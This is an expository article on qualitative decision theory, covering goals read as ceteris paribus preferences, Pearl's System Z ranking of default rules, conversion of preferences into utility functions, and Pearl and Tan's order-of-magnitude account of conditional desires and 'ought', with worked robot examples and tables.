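# Conditional Preferences and Qualitative Goals: How to State What an Agent Should Want Under Uncertainty

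## Goals, preferences and default rules

Qualitative decision theory is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how an agent can choose sensibly from rough information about what is likely and what is desirable, without exact probabilities or a numerical value for every outcome. It took shape in the early 1990s among researchers in knowledge representation, the part of AI that studies how to write down facts, rules and wishes so that a program can reason with them. Much of the early work started from the practical problem of telling an artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or a software assistant, what to aim for when it acts on a person's behalf. People seldom state their wishes completely. They give a general instruction, mention an exception or two, and rely on the listener to know how things usually go.

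### The planning goal and how it fails

A classical AI planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to a goal. The goal is a condition, such as "part A is at location L", that divides all possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A plan succeeds if it ends in any state that satisfies the condition.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that this division is too crude to guide action. It gives a planner no basis for choosing between two plans that both reach the goal, and no guidance when no plan reaches it. They illustrate the first defect with a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how many the monkey gets, how long it takes to get them and whether it slips on a peel along the way. Some of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than going without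 bananas, yet if the goal is the only standard, pursuing them is not irrational.

The second defect of goals, and the more damaging one for a robot at work, is that they do not rank the outcomes that fall short of them. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) gives the example of an agent told to have parts A and B at a location by 5 PM. If the agent cannot find B, it cannot achieve the goal, and delivering A alone on time counts the same as doing nothing. A person in the same position might bring A as close to 5 PM as possible, or bring substitute parts C and D. If the deadline is out of reach, it may even be best to wait until next week. The goal gives the agent no way to tell which of these its user would prefer. A robot that goes for coffee and finds the machine broken has the same problem, unless somebody has told it that tea is the next best thing.

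Sometimes an agent should not pursue a goal even though it can achieve it. In Boutilier's example, a firm prefers that its robot deliver parts within 24 hours, but not to a customer whose account is past due, unless that customer is important enough. Such preferences are defeasible, which means that more specific information can override them without contradiction. A goal defined as a fixed set of acceptable states does not allow for such exceptions.

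### Worlds, orderings and utilities

Both papers replace the two-way division with a ranking of worlds, also called outcomes. A world is a complete description of how things might be, giving every variable a value. With three yes/no variables (the coffee machine works, the robot brings coffee, the robot brings tea), there are eight worlds, some of them odd.

A preference ordering arranges worlds from better to worse. Wellman and Doyle use a total preorder, a transitive relation "at least as good as" that compares every pair of worlds in at least one direction. If world A is at least as good as world B but B is not at least as good as A, the agent strictly prefers A. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. A partial preorder leaves some pairs uncompared. Someone who has said only that they prefer coffee to tea, and a window seat to an aisle seat, has not yet compared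 coffee on the aisle with tea at the window. Leaving a pair uncompared is different from indifference, which is a judgement that two worlds are equally good. The old planning goal is a special case, an ordering with just two levels.

An ordering of worlds does not specify how much better one world is than another. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished qualitative preference from measurable value in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists this among the distinctions that shaped the later field. A utility function assigns each world a number. If only the order of the numbers matters, the utility is ordinal, and 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to 1, 2, 100. If the gaps matter too, the utility is numerical in the full sense.

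The gaps matter because actions have uncertain results. Under standard decision theory, an agent should maximise expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the largest sum.

EU(a) = Σ Pr(w | a) × U(w), summing over all worlds w

Suppose the robot can either fetch tea, which is certain to succeed, or walk to a coffee machine that works six times in ten and return with nothing if the machine is broken. Let coffee be worth 10, tea 5 and nothing 0. Going for coffee has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is better than 5 for tea. If tea is worth 8 instead, the robot still prefers coffee to tea and tea to nothing, but fetching tea is now the better choice, by 8 to 6. So the preference ordering, even with exact probabilities, is not enough to determine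 what the robot should do.

Decision analysts obtain the missing numbers by asking about gambles. For example, what is the lowest chance of coffee, with nothing otherwise, that you would accept in place of a certain cup of tea? An answer of 0.8 puts tea at 8 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (coffee). This method can take many questions, because n yes/no variables produce 2ⁿ worlds, so ten variables give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. Boutilier notes that even in the best case, fully calibrating the preference ranking takes at least as many queries as there are worlds, and that users may be unsure of the answers. The analyst also needs the probabilities. An analyst can shorten the interview by assuming that preferences over one variable do not depend on the others, but a conditional preference ("tea, if the machine is broken") violates that assumption.

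Boutilier's argument was meant for the many situations where the numbers are inconvenient or impossible to get, or where a rough ranking is good enough to act on. He did not dispute that full calibration is appropriate for some decisions, such as medical ones.

### Default rules and normality

Likelihood raises the same difficulty as value. Somebody who sends a robot for coffee expects the machine to work but could not give a probability for it. AI researchers already had a tool for such expectations, the default rule, which has the form "if A then normally B" and allows exceptions. The standard example is that birds fly. In ordinary logic, "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies" together imply that there are no penguins. Read as default rules, the three statements are consistent even if penguins exist. An agent that hears of a bird concludes that it flies, and withdraws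 the conclusion if it learns that the bird is a penguin.

Researchers give such rules a meaning by ranking worlds a second time, from the most expected to the most surprising, in what is called the normality ordering. In *What is a Default Priority?*, Boutilier takes "A normally implies B" to mean that B holds in the most normal of the worlds where A holds. B can still be false in less normal worlds where A holds.

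The levels can be numbered with a ranking function, usually written κ (kappa), which gives each world a non-negative integer. At least one world gets 0, and more surprising worlds get higher numbers. A proposition's rank is the rank of the most normal world in which it is true. "If A then normally B" then holds when κ(A and B) is lower than κ(A and not B). The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced these functions, and they are still in use. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) presents the ranks as degrees of disbelief that a person could assign directly, much as people can put numbers on the strength of a sensation.

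Many rankings will satisfy the same handful of rules, however. An agent could accept only the conclusions that hold in all of them, but Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, show that this yields few conclusions. For example, "birds fly" does not imply that red birds fly, because some ranking that satisfies the rule makes red birds an exception. Judea Pearl's System Z, published in 1990, allows more conclusions by committing the agent to a single ranking, the one that treats every world as being as normal as the rules permit.

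### System Z step by step

Take three rules:

1. Birds fly.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Penguins do not fly.

A world verifies the rule "if A then normally B" if A and B are both true in it, and breaks the rule if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the rule does not apply. A set of rules tolerates a rule if some world verifies that rule and breaks no rule in the set.

The procedure first finds the rules that the whole set tolerates. The set tolerates rule 1, because a flying bird that is not a penguin verifies it and violates no rule. It does not tolerate rule 2, because a penguin that is a bird would have to fly under rule 1 and not fly under rule 3. It does not tolerate rule 3 either, because a non-flying penguin would have to be a bird under rule 2 and so would have to fly under rule 1. Layer 0 therefore contains only rule 1.

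The procedure then removes rule 1 and repeats the test on the remaining rules. A penguin that is a bird and does not fly verifies both rule 2 and rule 3, so both go into layer 1 and no rules remain. If the procedure had reached a round in which it could not remove any rule, the set would have been inconsistent, like a set containing "birds fly" and "birds do not fly".

The layers determine the rank of every world. A world that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other world has a rank one higher than the highest layer containing a rule it breaks.

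| World | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| not a penguin, bird, flies | none | 0 |
| not a penguin, not a bird, flies | none | 0 |
| not a penguin, not a bird, does not fly | none | 0 |
| not a penguin, bird, does not fly | 1 | 1 |
| penguin, bird, does not fly | 1 | 1 |
| penguin, bird, flies | 3 | 2 |
| penguin, not a bird, does not fly | 2 | 2 |
| penguin, not a bird, flies | 2 and 3 | 2 |

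Komo and Beierle (2020) arrive at the same eight ranks in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*. They use these rules and an additional rule that penguins that are birds do not fly, which does not change the result.

No world could have a lower rank. Rule 1 puts every flightless bird at least one level above the most normal bird, so the flightless penguin-bird has rank 1 or more. Rules 2 and 3 put every other kind of penguin at least one level above the most normal penguin, so it has rank 2 or more. Goldszmidt and Pearl report that every consistent set of rules has exactly one minimal ranking, and that this procedure finds it.

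We can read conclusions directly from the table. Among penguins, the most normal world is the one at rank 1, so penguins are birds that do not fly. The toleration test gives the penguin rule priority over the bird rule because it is more specific, without anyone having to state that priority. It also now follows that red birds fly, since no rule mentions colour and adding a variable for it only splits each world into two of equal rank.

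A program doesn't have to write out the table either. Goldszmidt and Pearl show that sorting n rules into layers takes on the order of n² tests of whether some world satisfies a given formula, and that each query then takes on the order of log n more. Each test can be hard in the worst case, but the number of tests grows with the number of stated rules, not the number of worlds, which is much of the method's appeal when there are a million worlds.

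The method also has a well-known weakness, which appears when we add a fourth rule to layer 0, that birds have wings. A flightless penguin with wings breaks only rule 1, while one without wings breaks rules 1 and 4, but both have rank 1 because only the highest layer with a broken rule counts. System Z therefore leaves open whether penguins have wings. Because penguins are exceptional in one respect, they inherit nothing else from birds. Komo and Beierle call this the drowning problem and repair it by comparing which rules each world breaks within a layer, which makes the wingless penguin less normal. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) ranks worlds by a related method, due to Daniel Lehmann, in a logic of what people ought to do.

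Such repairs add conclusions without removing any. This fits the position Lehmann and Menachem Magidor took in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*. They had defined a construction called rational closure, of which Pearl's is a version. They held that any reasonable system should yield every conclusion in the rational closure and might yield more.

### Ranks as orders of magnitude

The ranks can also be read in terms of probability. Goldszmidt and Pearl write the probability of each world in powers of a very small number ε, and the lowest power that appears is the world's rank. A probability of 1 − cε, for some constant c, has rank 0, and one of ε² − cε⁴ has rank 2. If ε were one in a hundred, rank 1 would mean roughly one chance in a hundred and rank 2 one in ten thousand. "If A then normally B" then means that the probability of B given A is at least 1 − ε. They also describe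 the ranks in terms of belief. A proposition at rank 0 is possible, while at ranks 1, 2 and 3 the agent believes its negation, believes it strongly, and believes it very strongly.

The rules for calculating with ranks follow from this reading. Ranks add when probabilities multiply, and when probabilities add, the rank of the whole is the lowest rank among the parts, because the largest term dominates. The rank of B given A is κ(A and B) minus κ(A). In the table above, flying penguins have rank 2 and penguins have rank 1, so meeting a penguin is surprising by one level, and seeing it fly is surprising by one more.

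One benefit of this coarseness is that an agent that believes A and believes B also believes both together. This does not hold if belief means probability above a threshold. Two independent statements at 0.92 each pass a threshold of 0.9, but their conjunction, at about 0.85, does not. The drawback, as Goldszmidt and Pearl concede, is that many small probabilities never add up to a strong argument. If a machine has a thousand independent parts, each with one chance in a hundred of failing, some part is almost certain to fail. But "some part fails" still has rank 1 on the ranking scale, so the agent goes on believing that the machine will work. Goldszmidt and Pearl think this tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short. It is harder to accept for an agent that will act on the belief when a failure would be expensive.

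### The question the field set itself

Default rules offered a way to rank every world from a few loose statements about what is normal, and preferences seemed to have the same form. "Bring coffee, but if the machine is broken bring tea" has the structure of "birds fly, but penguins do not". Boutilier used the same conditional logic for preferences and default rules, with one ordering of worlds for preference and a separate one for normality. Wellman and Doyle instead read a goal as a preference that holds ceteris paribus, "all else being equal", and several researchers applied System Z to the preferences themselves.

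The normality and preference orderings have to stay separate because a world can be normal but unwelcome. Overdue accounts may be the usual case, for example, even though the firm would rather have been paid. An agent needs both orderings before it can act, since what it should aim for depends on what its user prefers and what it expects to find. Boutilier proposed that the agent infer goals from the user's rough preferences and expectations, together with the facts it knew, so that the user would not have to state the goals. The problem was to find rules of inference that would produce goals the user would recognise.

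## Goals read as preferences, all else being equal

A user might give a robot two goals, p (part A is at a location) and q (part B is at the same location). The simplest way to turn goals into preferences is to rank every world where a goal holds at least as high as every world where it fails. This works for a single goal but causes trouble with two. Goal p requires a world with only A at the location to be at least as good as a world with only B there, and goal q requires the reverse. The robot must then be indifferent between the two worlds, whatever the user thinks.

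Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved that the same thing happens with any number of independent goals. The ranking collapses to three levels: total success, partial success and total failure. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, give the example of somebody who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long ones. On this reading, a well-paid job with long hours is exactly as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the job seeker cannot prefer either one.

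### The definition

Wellman and Doyle avoid the collapse by comparing only worlds that match in every other respect. They describe each world by a list of attributes, which they call a framing. One attribute records whether p holds, and the rest, r, records everything else. Then p is a goal if

(p, r) ≽ (¬p, r) for every r for which both worlds are possible,

where ≽ means "at least as good as" and ¬p means "not p". It is a strict goal if at least one of these comparisons is strict. Circumstances can therefore make a goal pointless but never harmful. If the customer has cancelled the order, the user may not care whether A arrives. But if there is any situation in which the user would rather A did not arrive, all else being equal, then p is not a goal at all.

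Under this definition, the hungry monkey can have bananas as a goal and still prefer having no bananas to having them and slipping on a peel, because those two worlds differ in more than bananas. For the same reason, achieving a goal need not raise expected utility. The action that makes p true may also change r, as when the robot delivers part A but knocks over a shelf on the way. The definition covers only desire. In most planning systems, adopting a goal also commits the agent to pursuing it, but Wellman and Doyle deliberately left commitment out.

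The idea goes back to von Wright's book *The Logic of Preference* (1963), which set out rules for rewriting statements of the form "p over q" until a reader could check their consistency. Under one rule, preferring p to q means preferring p without q to q without p. Another rule, called amplification, supplies the "all else being equal". It says that a person prefers p to q exactly when they prefer p-and-r to q-and-r, and also p-and-not-r to q-and-not-r, for every r that p and q do not mention. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella but might still choose an umbrella with boots over a raincoat without boots. That choice is consistent with the preference because amplification only compares the raincoat and the umbrella when both come with boots or both come without.

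Von Wright (1972), in *The logic of preference reconsidered*, asked whether a state is good if a person prefers it to its contradictory, all else being equal. Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal has the same form. Von Wright found that defining good this way clashed with deep-rooted intuitions about value, and thought a better definition would compare states with a world that is neither good nor bad. A patient, for example, can prefer an amputation to none without thinking it good. The objection matters less for a robot, which only has to choose between p and not-p.

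### Two goals, four worlds

With the new definition, the two delivery goals imply five comparisons among the four possible worlds.

| Comparison | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| A and B ≽ B only | p is a goal |
| A only ≽ neither | p is a goal |
| A and B ≽ A only | q is a goal |
| B only ≽ neither | q is a goal |
| A and B ≽ neither | chaining two of the above |
| A only against B only | undetermined |

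This fixes part of the problem with the classical planning goal. A robot that cannot find B can now infer that delivering A alone is at least as good as delivering nothing, and strictly better if the user's preference for A is strict when B is missing. If the robot can carry only one part, the goals don't determine which one to bring, because "A only" and "B only" differ in two attributes and neither goal applies to the pair. Doyle and colleagues proved that if goals on separate variables do not connect two worlds by such a chain, some preference ordering that respects all the goals ranks the pair one way and another ranks it the opposite way, so the goals imply no ranking between them.

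As the number of goals grows, they order a smaller share of the pairs of worlds. Ten independent goals, with no other variables, order only about one pair in nine. Variables that are not goals reduce the share further. Suppose the robot may also scratch the floor, and the user has not mentioned floors. There are now eight worlds, and the two goals order only ten of the 28 pairs. They do not rank a world with both parts and a scratched floor against one with no parts and a clean floor. Wellman and Doyle concluded that goals alone do not determine what an agent should do, and that the user has to add how strongly they prefer one goal to another and how the goals interact.

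Doyle and colleagues gave users a way to add some of this. They define "p over q" for any two propositions p and q. It holds if every world where p is true and q is false is at least as good as every world where p is false and q is true, provided the two worlds agree on all variables that p and q do not depend on. A goal p is the special case "p over not-p". If the user adds "A over B" to the two delivery goals, the four worlds fall into a complete order: both parts, A only, B only, neither.

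Statements of this kind are not always transitive. No world makes a tautology false, so "p over a tautology" and "a tautology over q" both hold trivially. If the relation were transitive, "p over q" would then hold for any p and q. But Doyle and colleagues prove transitivity for the ordinary case of separate variables and their negations, so "coffee over tea" and "tea over water" imply "coffee over water".

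### Why the parts of a goal need not be goals

Planning programs routinely split a goal such as "p and q" into two subgoals, p and q. Doyle and colleagues give an ordering of four worlds in which this fails: p and q together are best, neither is next, p alone is worse, and q alone is worst. For instance, a user may want a pair of shoes from the shop but would rather have no shoes than one. "Both shoes" is a goal because it beats all three alternatives. It logically implies "the left shoe", which is not a goal because the user would prefer not to have the left shoe without the right. If the shop has only the left shoe, a robot that treats each shoe as a separate goal will bring it home and leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing.

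A proposition can imply something worse than itself, because what it implies may also be true in worse worlds. For example, taking medicine may be a goal even though "taking medicine or poison", which it implies, is not.

| Step | Valid? |
|---|---|
| p and q are goals, so "p and q" is a goal | Yes, if each is a variable, a negated variable or a conjunction of these, and they share no variables |
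| p and q are goals, so "p or q" is a goal | Yes, if they share no variables |
| p is a goal and q is over p, so q is a goal | Yes, for single variables and their negations |
| "p and q" is a goal, so p is a goal | No (one shoe) |
| "p or q" is a goal, so p is a goal | No (lunch from either of two cafés is welcome, but two lunches are worse than one) |
| p is a goal, so "p or q" is a goal | No (medicine or poison) |

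Unlike combining goals, splitting them is not usually safe, yet planners rely on it to make hard problems manageable. Doyle and Wellman argued that a planner that splits goals either risks acting against the user's preferences or relies on an extra, unstated assumption about them. They wanted planners to keep splitting goals and designers to make the assumption explicit. In the shoe example, the assumption is that the value of one shoe does not depend on the other.

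### What counts as everything else

The definition depends heavily on what the agent holds fixed, which depends on how someone has chosen to describe the world. In Wellman and Doyle's example, a person wants to wear a raincoat in the rain but not otherwise. If the attributes are "raincoat" and "rain", then neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal, as one would expect. But the same four worlds can also be described by three different attributes.

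| World | Raincoat | Raincoat and no rain | No raincoat and no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat, rain | yes | no | no |
| coat, no rain | yes | yes | no |
| no coat, rain | no | no | no |
| no coat, no rain | no | no | yes |

To test whether the raincoat is a goal, we compare worlds that differ in the first column and agree in the other two. The only such pair is the two rainy worlds, where the person prefers the coat. So the raincoat becomes a goal, although nothing about the person or the weather has changed. Replacing "no rain" with "rain" in the last two columns makes going without the raincoat a goal instead.

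Wellman and Doyle show that this case fits a general pattern. If some description makes neither p nor not-p a strict goal, then either the person is indifferent about p in every description, or some descriptions make p a strict goal and others make not-p one. Exactness is a partial safeguard. A description is exact if every combination of attribute values is a possible world, which is not true of the table above. A goal in an exact description is a goal in all of them. But real domains contain many impossible combinations, so exactness can be hard to achieve.

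Information has the same effect as redescription because it also removes worlds from the comparison. An agent that knows it is raining need only compare rainy worlds, and among those the raincoat is a goal. Doyle and colleagues prove more generally that whenever "p over q" fails, some restriction on the possible worlds makes q strictly preferred to p.

The user can fix the raincoat goal by building the condition into it ("if it rains, I wear a raincoat") or by replacing it with a more basic goal, such as staying dry. The user can also state the goal only for worlds where it is raining, an approach that Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl later developed into conditional desires.

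Overlapping propositions cause a different problem. In the logic of relative desire, the agent holds fixed only the variables that do not appear in the statement. "Coffee over tea" therefore compares the drinks with the milk held constant. "Coffee without milk over tea" includes milk, so milk can vary, and black coffee must be at least as good as tea with or without milk. The more variables a statement contains, the fewer the agent holds fixed and the stronger the statement becomes. A goal that depends on every variable therefore has the absolute reading, in which every world that satisfies it is at least as good as every world that does not.

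Von Wright's amplification rule has a related weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians cannot combine the rule with substitution, the ordinary step of replacing a letter with any formula. The rule is about an r that does not appear in p or q. If p replaces r, the rule requires a comparison involving "p and not p", which no world satisfies.

In 1994, Doyle and Wellman proposed that the modeller specify what "all else" means separately, instead of inferring it from the wording. The modeller does this with a contextual equivalence, a function that takes a set of propositions and groups worlds into classes. Worlds in the same class count as the same apart from those propositions. Then p is weakly preferred to q if ω ≽ ω′ whenever p holds without q in ω, q holds without p in ω′, and the function puts ω and ω′ in the same class for p and q. Holding a list of variables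 constant is one of many ways to define such a function.

This removes the dependence on wording, but somebody still has to choose the function, and the theory does not determine which choice is right. Without further conditions on the function, Doyle and Wellman can derive only elementary rules, such as the rule that "p over q" implies "not-q over not-p". To recover the rules for combining goals, they need conditions that make the function behave much like a list of separate variables.

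Gaps among the possible worlds also cause trouble. Doyle and Wellman give an example with five individuals. Four are tall or medium in height and thin or trim in build, and the fifth is short and fat. Preferences for taller and for thinner individuals don't rank the fifth against the others, even though the fifth is worst on both counts, because nobody else shares their height or build. They suggest adding fictitious individuals, such as one who is short and trim, to complete the chain of comparisons.

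van Benthem and colleagues build on this work by writing the "else" into the statement itself. Each preference carries a list of formulas, and the agent compares two worlds only if they agree on everything in the list. That at least shows the reader what the speaker meant to hold equal. They give a complete set of axioms for finite lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the case of arbitrary infinite lists is still open.

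None of these versions allows exceptions. Boutilier's firm prefers prompt delivery except for overdue accounts, so prompt delivery is not one of its goals in this sense, because a single reversal disqualifies it. Doyle and Wellman thought that Boutilier's alternative, "all else being normal", captured the default character of preferences more directly, while their own "all else being equal" suited patterns that hold in every context.

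### From statements to numbers

Even a consistent set of ceteris paribus statements is slow to use if an agent must search for a chain of comparisons each time it ranks two outcomes. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, convert the statements into a utility function. They first rewrite each statement as patterns of 1, 0 and ∗, where ∗ means "any value, the same on both sides". If the first position is part A and the second is part B, a strict preference for having A becomes 1∗ ≻ 0∗, and one for having B becomes ∗1 ≻ ∗0. They then draw a graph with a node for each world and an arrow from the better world to the worse in every pair that fits a pattern. If the statements are consistent, the arrows never form a loop.

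The graph then gives several ways to assign each world a number. One is to count the steps on the longest path leading down from the world, and another is to count all the worlds below it. A third is a topological sort, which lists the worlds in any order consistent with the arrows and numbers them by position.

| World | Longest path down | Worlds below | One topological sort |
|---|---|---|---|
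| A and B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three functions agree with everything the user stated, but they can differ widely on the rest. McGeachie and Doyle give an example with seven outcomes, one of which appears in no preference. The longest-path function gives that outcome 0, the lowest value. A fourth function, which counts down from the top of the graph instead of up from the bottom, gives it the highest value. The choice between these two functions therefore determines whether an agent would avoid outcomes that nobody had mentioned or readily bring them about.

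The numbers are also only ordinal. Suppose the robot can either deliver A for certain or take an even chance between delivering both parts and delivering neither. The two options tie at 1 under the longest-path numbers, the gamble wins by 1.5 to 1 when we count the worlds below, and the certain delivery wins by 2 to 1.5 under the topological sort. The user has not expressed any view about gambles, so these rankings come entirely from the method of assigning numbers. This limitation matters because McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in the companion paper *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, motivate the conversion by the need to compute expected utilities repeatedly.

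The direct method also takes a lot of computation. With N variables the graph has 2ᴺ nodes, and the work depends on the number of arrows, which can also grow exponentially. Four short rules over four variables are enough to put all 16 worlds in a single line, so the longest path runs through all of them. Twenty rules of the same kind over twenty variables would give a path through more than a million worlds. Storing some values in advance shifts the work without removing it. McGeachie and Doyle point out that this particular order has a much simpler utility function than path length, and they leave the true complexity of the problem open.

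Their companion paper reduces the cost by splitting the variables into groups. The program starts by assuming that preferences over each variable are independent of all the others. It then looks for pairs of rules that show otherwise, such as a preference for one variable that reverses when another changes, and merges the variables involved. It builds a small graph and a small utility function for each group, and adds them up with weights:

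u(w) = t₁u₁(w) + t₂u₂(w) + … + tₖuₖ(w)

Rules that are consistent overall can still conflict within a group. A constraint solver therefore selects which rules each group may violate, provided that every rule holds in at least one group. A linear program then searches for weights under which the total satisfies every rule. If no such weights exist, the method can merge groups and try again, or return to the single large graph.

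If twenty variables form five groups of four, the method needs five graphs of 16 worlds each, or 80 nodes in total, instead of one graph with 1,048,576. McGeachie and Doyle find that it takes polynomial time if the groups have about log N variables each and conflicts are few, but exponential time in the worst case. The reduction in nodes also depends on treating variables as independent until a rule links them. If a user doesn't state that a left shoe is useful only with the right one, the utility function will value each shoe separately.

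## Pearl and Tan's ranking of worlds by conditional desires

McGeachie and Doyle's utility functions can't guide choices between gambles, because those choices depend on how likely the outcomes are and how much better one is than another. Nine years earlier, Pearl had shown in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) how an agent could reason with rough degrees of both. He wanted to explain sentences of the form "you ought to do A if C", such as "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". He left moral duties aside and considered only advice about avoiding danger and pursuing safety. On his account, such a sentence means that if you observe, believe or know C, then the expected utility of doing A is much higher than that of not doing A.

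### Expected utility in orders of magnitude

Pearl makes "much higher" precise with two sets of ranks. The κ ranks described earlier measure likelihood, so a world with rank k has a probability of around εᵏ, where ε is a very small number. The μ ranks measure desirability on a matching scale. A world with rank +i has a utility of around 1/εⁱ, one with rank −i has a utility of around −1/εⁱ, and one with rank 0 is merely bearable. One action is much better than another if its expected utility has a higher rank, which makes it better by a factor of about 1/ε.

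Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and εᵏ times 1/εⁱ is 1/εⁱ⁻ᵏ. The agent can therefore subtract the surprise of an outcome from its desirability. For each action, it calculates two numbers:

n⁺ = the largest value of i − κ among the desirable outcomes, or 0 if that is larger

n⁻ = the largest value of i − κ among the undesirable outcomes, or 0 if that is larger

The action's rank is n⁺ − n⁻, unless the two numbers are equal and above zero, in which case it is ambiguous.

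Suppose a robot can carry a part through a chemical store instead of going round it. The shortcut normally saves a few minutes, an outcome with rank +1. But the robot might knock over a drum and start a fire, which has rank −4. Going round has rank 0. The right choice depends on how surprising a fire would be.

| Surprise of a fire | n⁺ | n⁻ | Rank of the shortcut | Expected utility if ε = 0.01 |
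|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | −1 | about −9,900 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | ambiguous | about 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | +1 | about 99 |

In the top row, the chance of a fire is roughly one in ten thousand, and the robot should still go round. In the bottom row, a fire is so unlikely that the shortcut is worth taking. The middle row is a near tie, and the ranks are too coarse to settle it. An agent that considered only what it normally expected would take the shortcut in all three cases.

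This result depends on having a long enough scale. Pearl's *A Calculus of Pragmatic Obligation*, an earlier version of the paper, defined desirability with only three values (very undesirable, bearable and very desirable) and mentioned a longer scale as an extension. The later version allows any whole number and uses three values only as a simple first case. With three values, the worst outcome has rank −1. A single unit of surprise brings that to 0, so a disaster the agent does not regard as a serious possibility can never affect its choice.

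The three-valued version treats ties differently. If an action might lead to either disaster or great success, and neither would be surprising, Pearl gives it the lowest rank. He reasons that people often say "ought" to steer others away from such situations, as in "you ought to invest in something safer". He accepts that other attitudes to risk are legitimate.

The formula for the longer scale can put actions in the wrong order because it subtracts n⁻ from n⁺. Suppose a risky investment could bring a gain of rank 3 or a loss of rank 2, neither of them surprising, while a safe investment could bring a gain of rank 2 and no loss. The formula gives the risky investment a rank of 3 − 2 = 1 and the safe one a rank of 2. But the risky investment is far better, since 1/ε³ − 1/ε² is about 1/ε³, while the safe investment is worth only about 1/ε². If ε is 0.01, the risky investment is worth about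 990,000 and the safe one about 10,000. The agent can avoid the error by using whichever of n⁺ and n⁻ is larger, with a plus sign for n⁺ and a minus sign for n⁻. The robot's choice of route is the same under either rule.

### Why the agent needs a causal graph

The umbrella advice illustrates the full test. Suppose rain without clouds has a surprise rank of 1, everything else has a surprise rank of 0, and being in the rain without an umbrella has a desirability of −1. If it is cloudy, rain and having no umbrella are both serious possibilities, so leaving the umbrella to chance has a rank of −1. Taking it has a rank of 0, so you ought to take it. This test compares taking an umbrella with leaving the matter to chance, but Pearl notes that one could equally require an action to beat both leaving the matter to chance and deliberately doing the opposite.

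By the same calculation, if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Pearl calls this useless advice. Neither set of ranks specifies what the agent can control, so he proposes to represent that in a causal graph, the third part of his account. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An action beyond the agent's power has a costly precondition, and the action has no effect until the agent satisfies it.

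The graph's main purpose is to separate doing from observing. In a drought, finding the ground wet is evidence that it has rained, but watering the ground is not. An agent that observes a variable's value revises its beliefs about the variable's causes as well as its effects. Acting sets the value directly, so only the variable's effects can change.

Pearl illustrates the difference with two robots in a dark room. One complains about the dark, and the other tells it to push the light switch up. When the first replies that the switch is already up, the second tells it to push the switch down. Both pieces of advice are sensible because, in the graph, the light depends on both the switch's position and its type. A normal switch turns the light on when pushed up, while an abnormal one does so when pushed down. An abnormal switch has a surprise rank of 1.

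At first the robots know only that the light is off. The least surprising explanation is a normal switch in the down position, so pushing it up should turn on the light. Once they learn that the switch is already up, they can infer that it is abnormal and that pushing it down should work.

The second step needs another assumption, because normal switches are still less surprising than abnormal ones in general, and the agent might otherwise expect the switch to be normal again after the push. Pearl assumes that things stay as they are unless something causes them to change, and he adds at least one unit of surprise for every change without a cause, such as a switch spontaneously becoming normal. Changes with a cause get no such penalty, so the agent can update its beliefs through a long series of observations and actions without storing a separate graph for every moment.

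The account covers one action at a time. For "You ought to get some food", Pearl assumes that you will then eat it. He warns that taking such later steps for granted does not work for plans in which one action's only purpose is to make another possible.

Pearl also argued that philosophers who had looked for general laws of "ought" were unlikely to find many. An agent's beliefs, desires and causal graph can vary so freely that almost any proposed law fails for some combination of them. One law that survives is that if you ought to do A given C, then it is false that you ought to do not-A given C. Another is that if you ought to do A whether or not C holds, then you ought to do A without checking C. He doubted that it was worth building a logic from so few laws, since in practice an agent would need the full set of ranks and the graph anyway.

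### Desires as constraints on a ranking

Those ranks are hard for a user to supply. Pearl suggests letting desirability depend on a few selected variables, so that the user doesn't have to rank each world separately. But the user still has to measure likelihood and desirability in the same unit, ε, or the subtraction makes no sense. Boutilier accepted that a shared unit allows stronger conclusions but thought it required too much of the input for the system to count as truly qualitative.

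In *Specification and Evaluation of Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Tan and Pearl (1994) used input closer to what users can easily provide. The user states conditional desires of the form "desire A if B", and the agent uses them to rank the worlds. Boutilier describes these sentences as having a ceteris paribus reading similar to Doyle and Wellman's. "Desire a raincoat if it rains" means that when it rains, wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one, all else being equal. It does not compare wearing a raincoat with not wearing one on dry days, so it avoids the trouble that Wellman and Doyle had with the unconditional goal of wearing a raincoat.

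Each sentence is a constraint on rankings, and a ranking is admissible if it satisfies all of them. Usually many rankings are admissible. The raincoat sentence, for example, does not compare any rainy world with any dry one. Tan and Pearl fill such gaps by choosing a compact ranking, which keeps worlds as close to equally preferred as the constraints allow.

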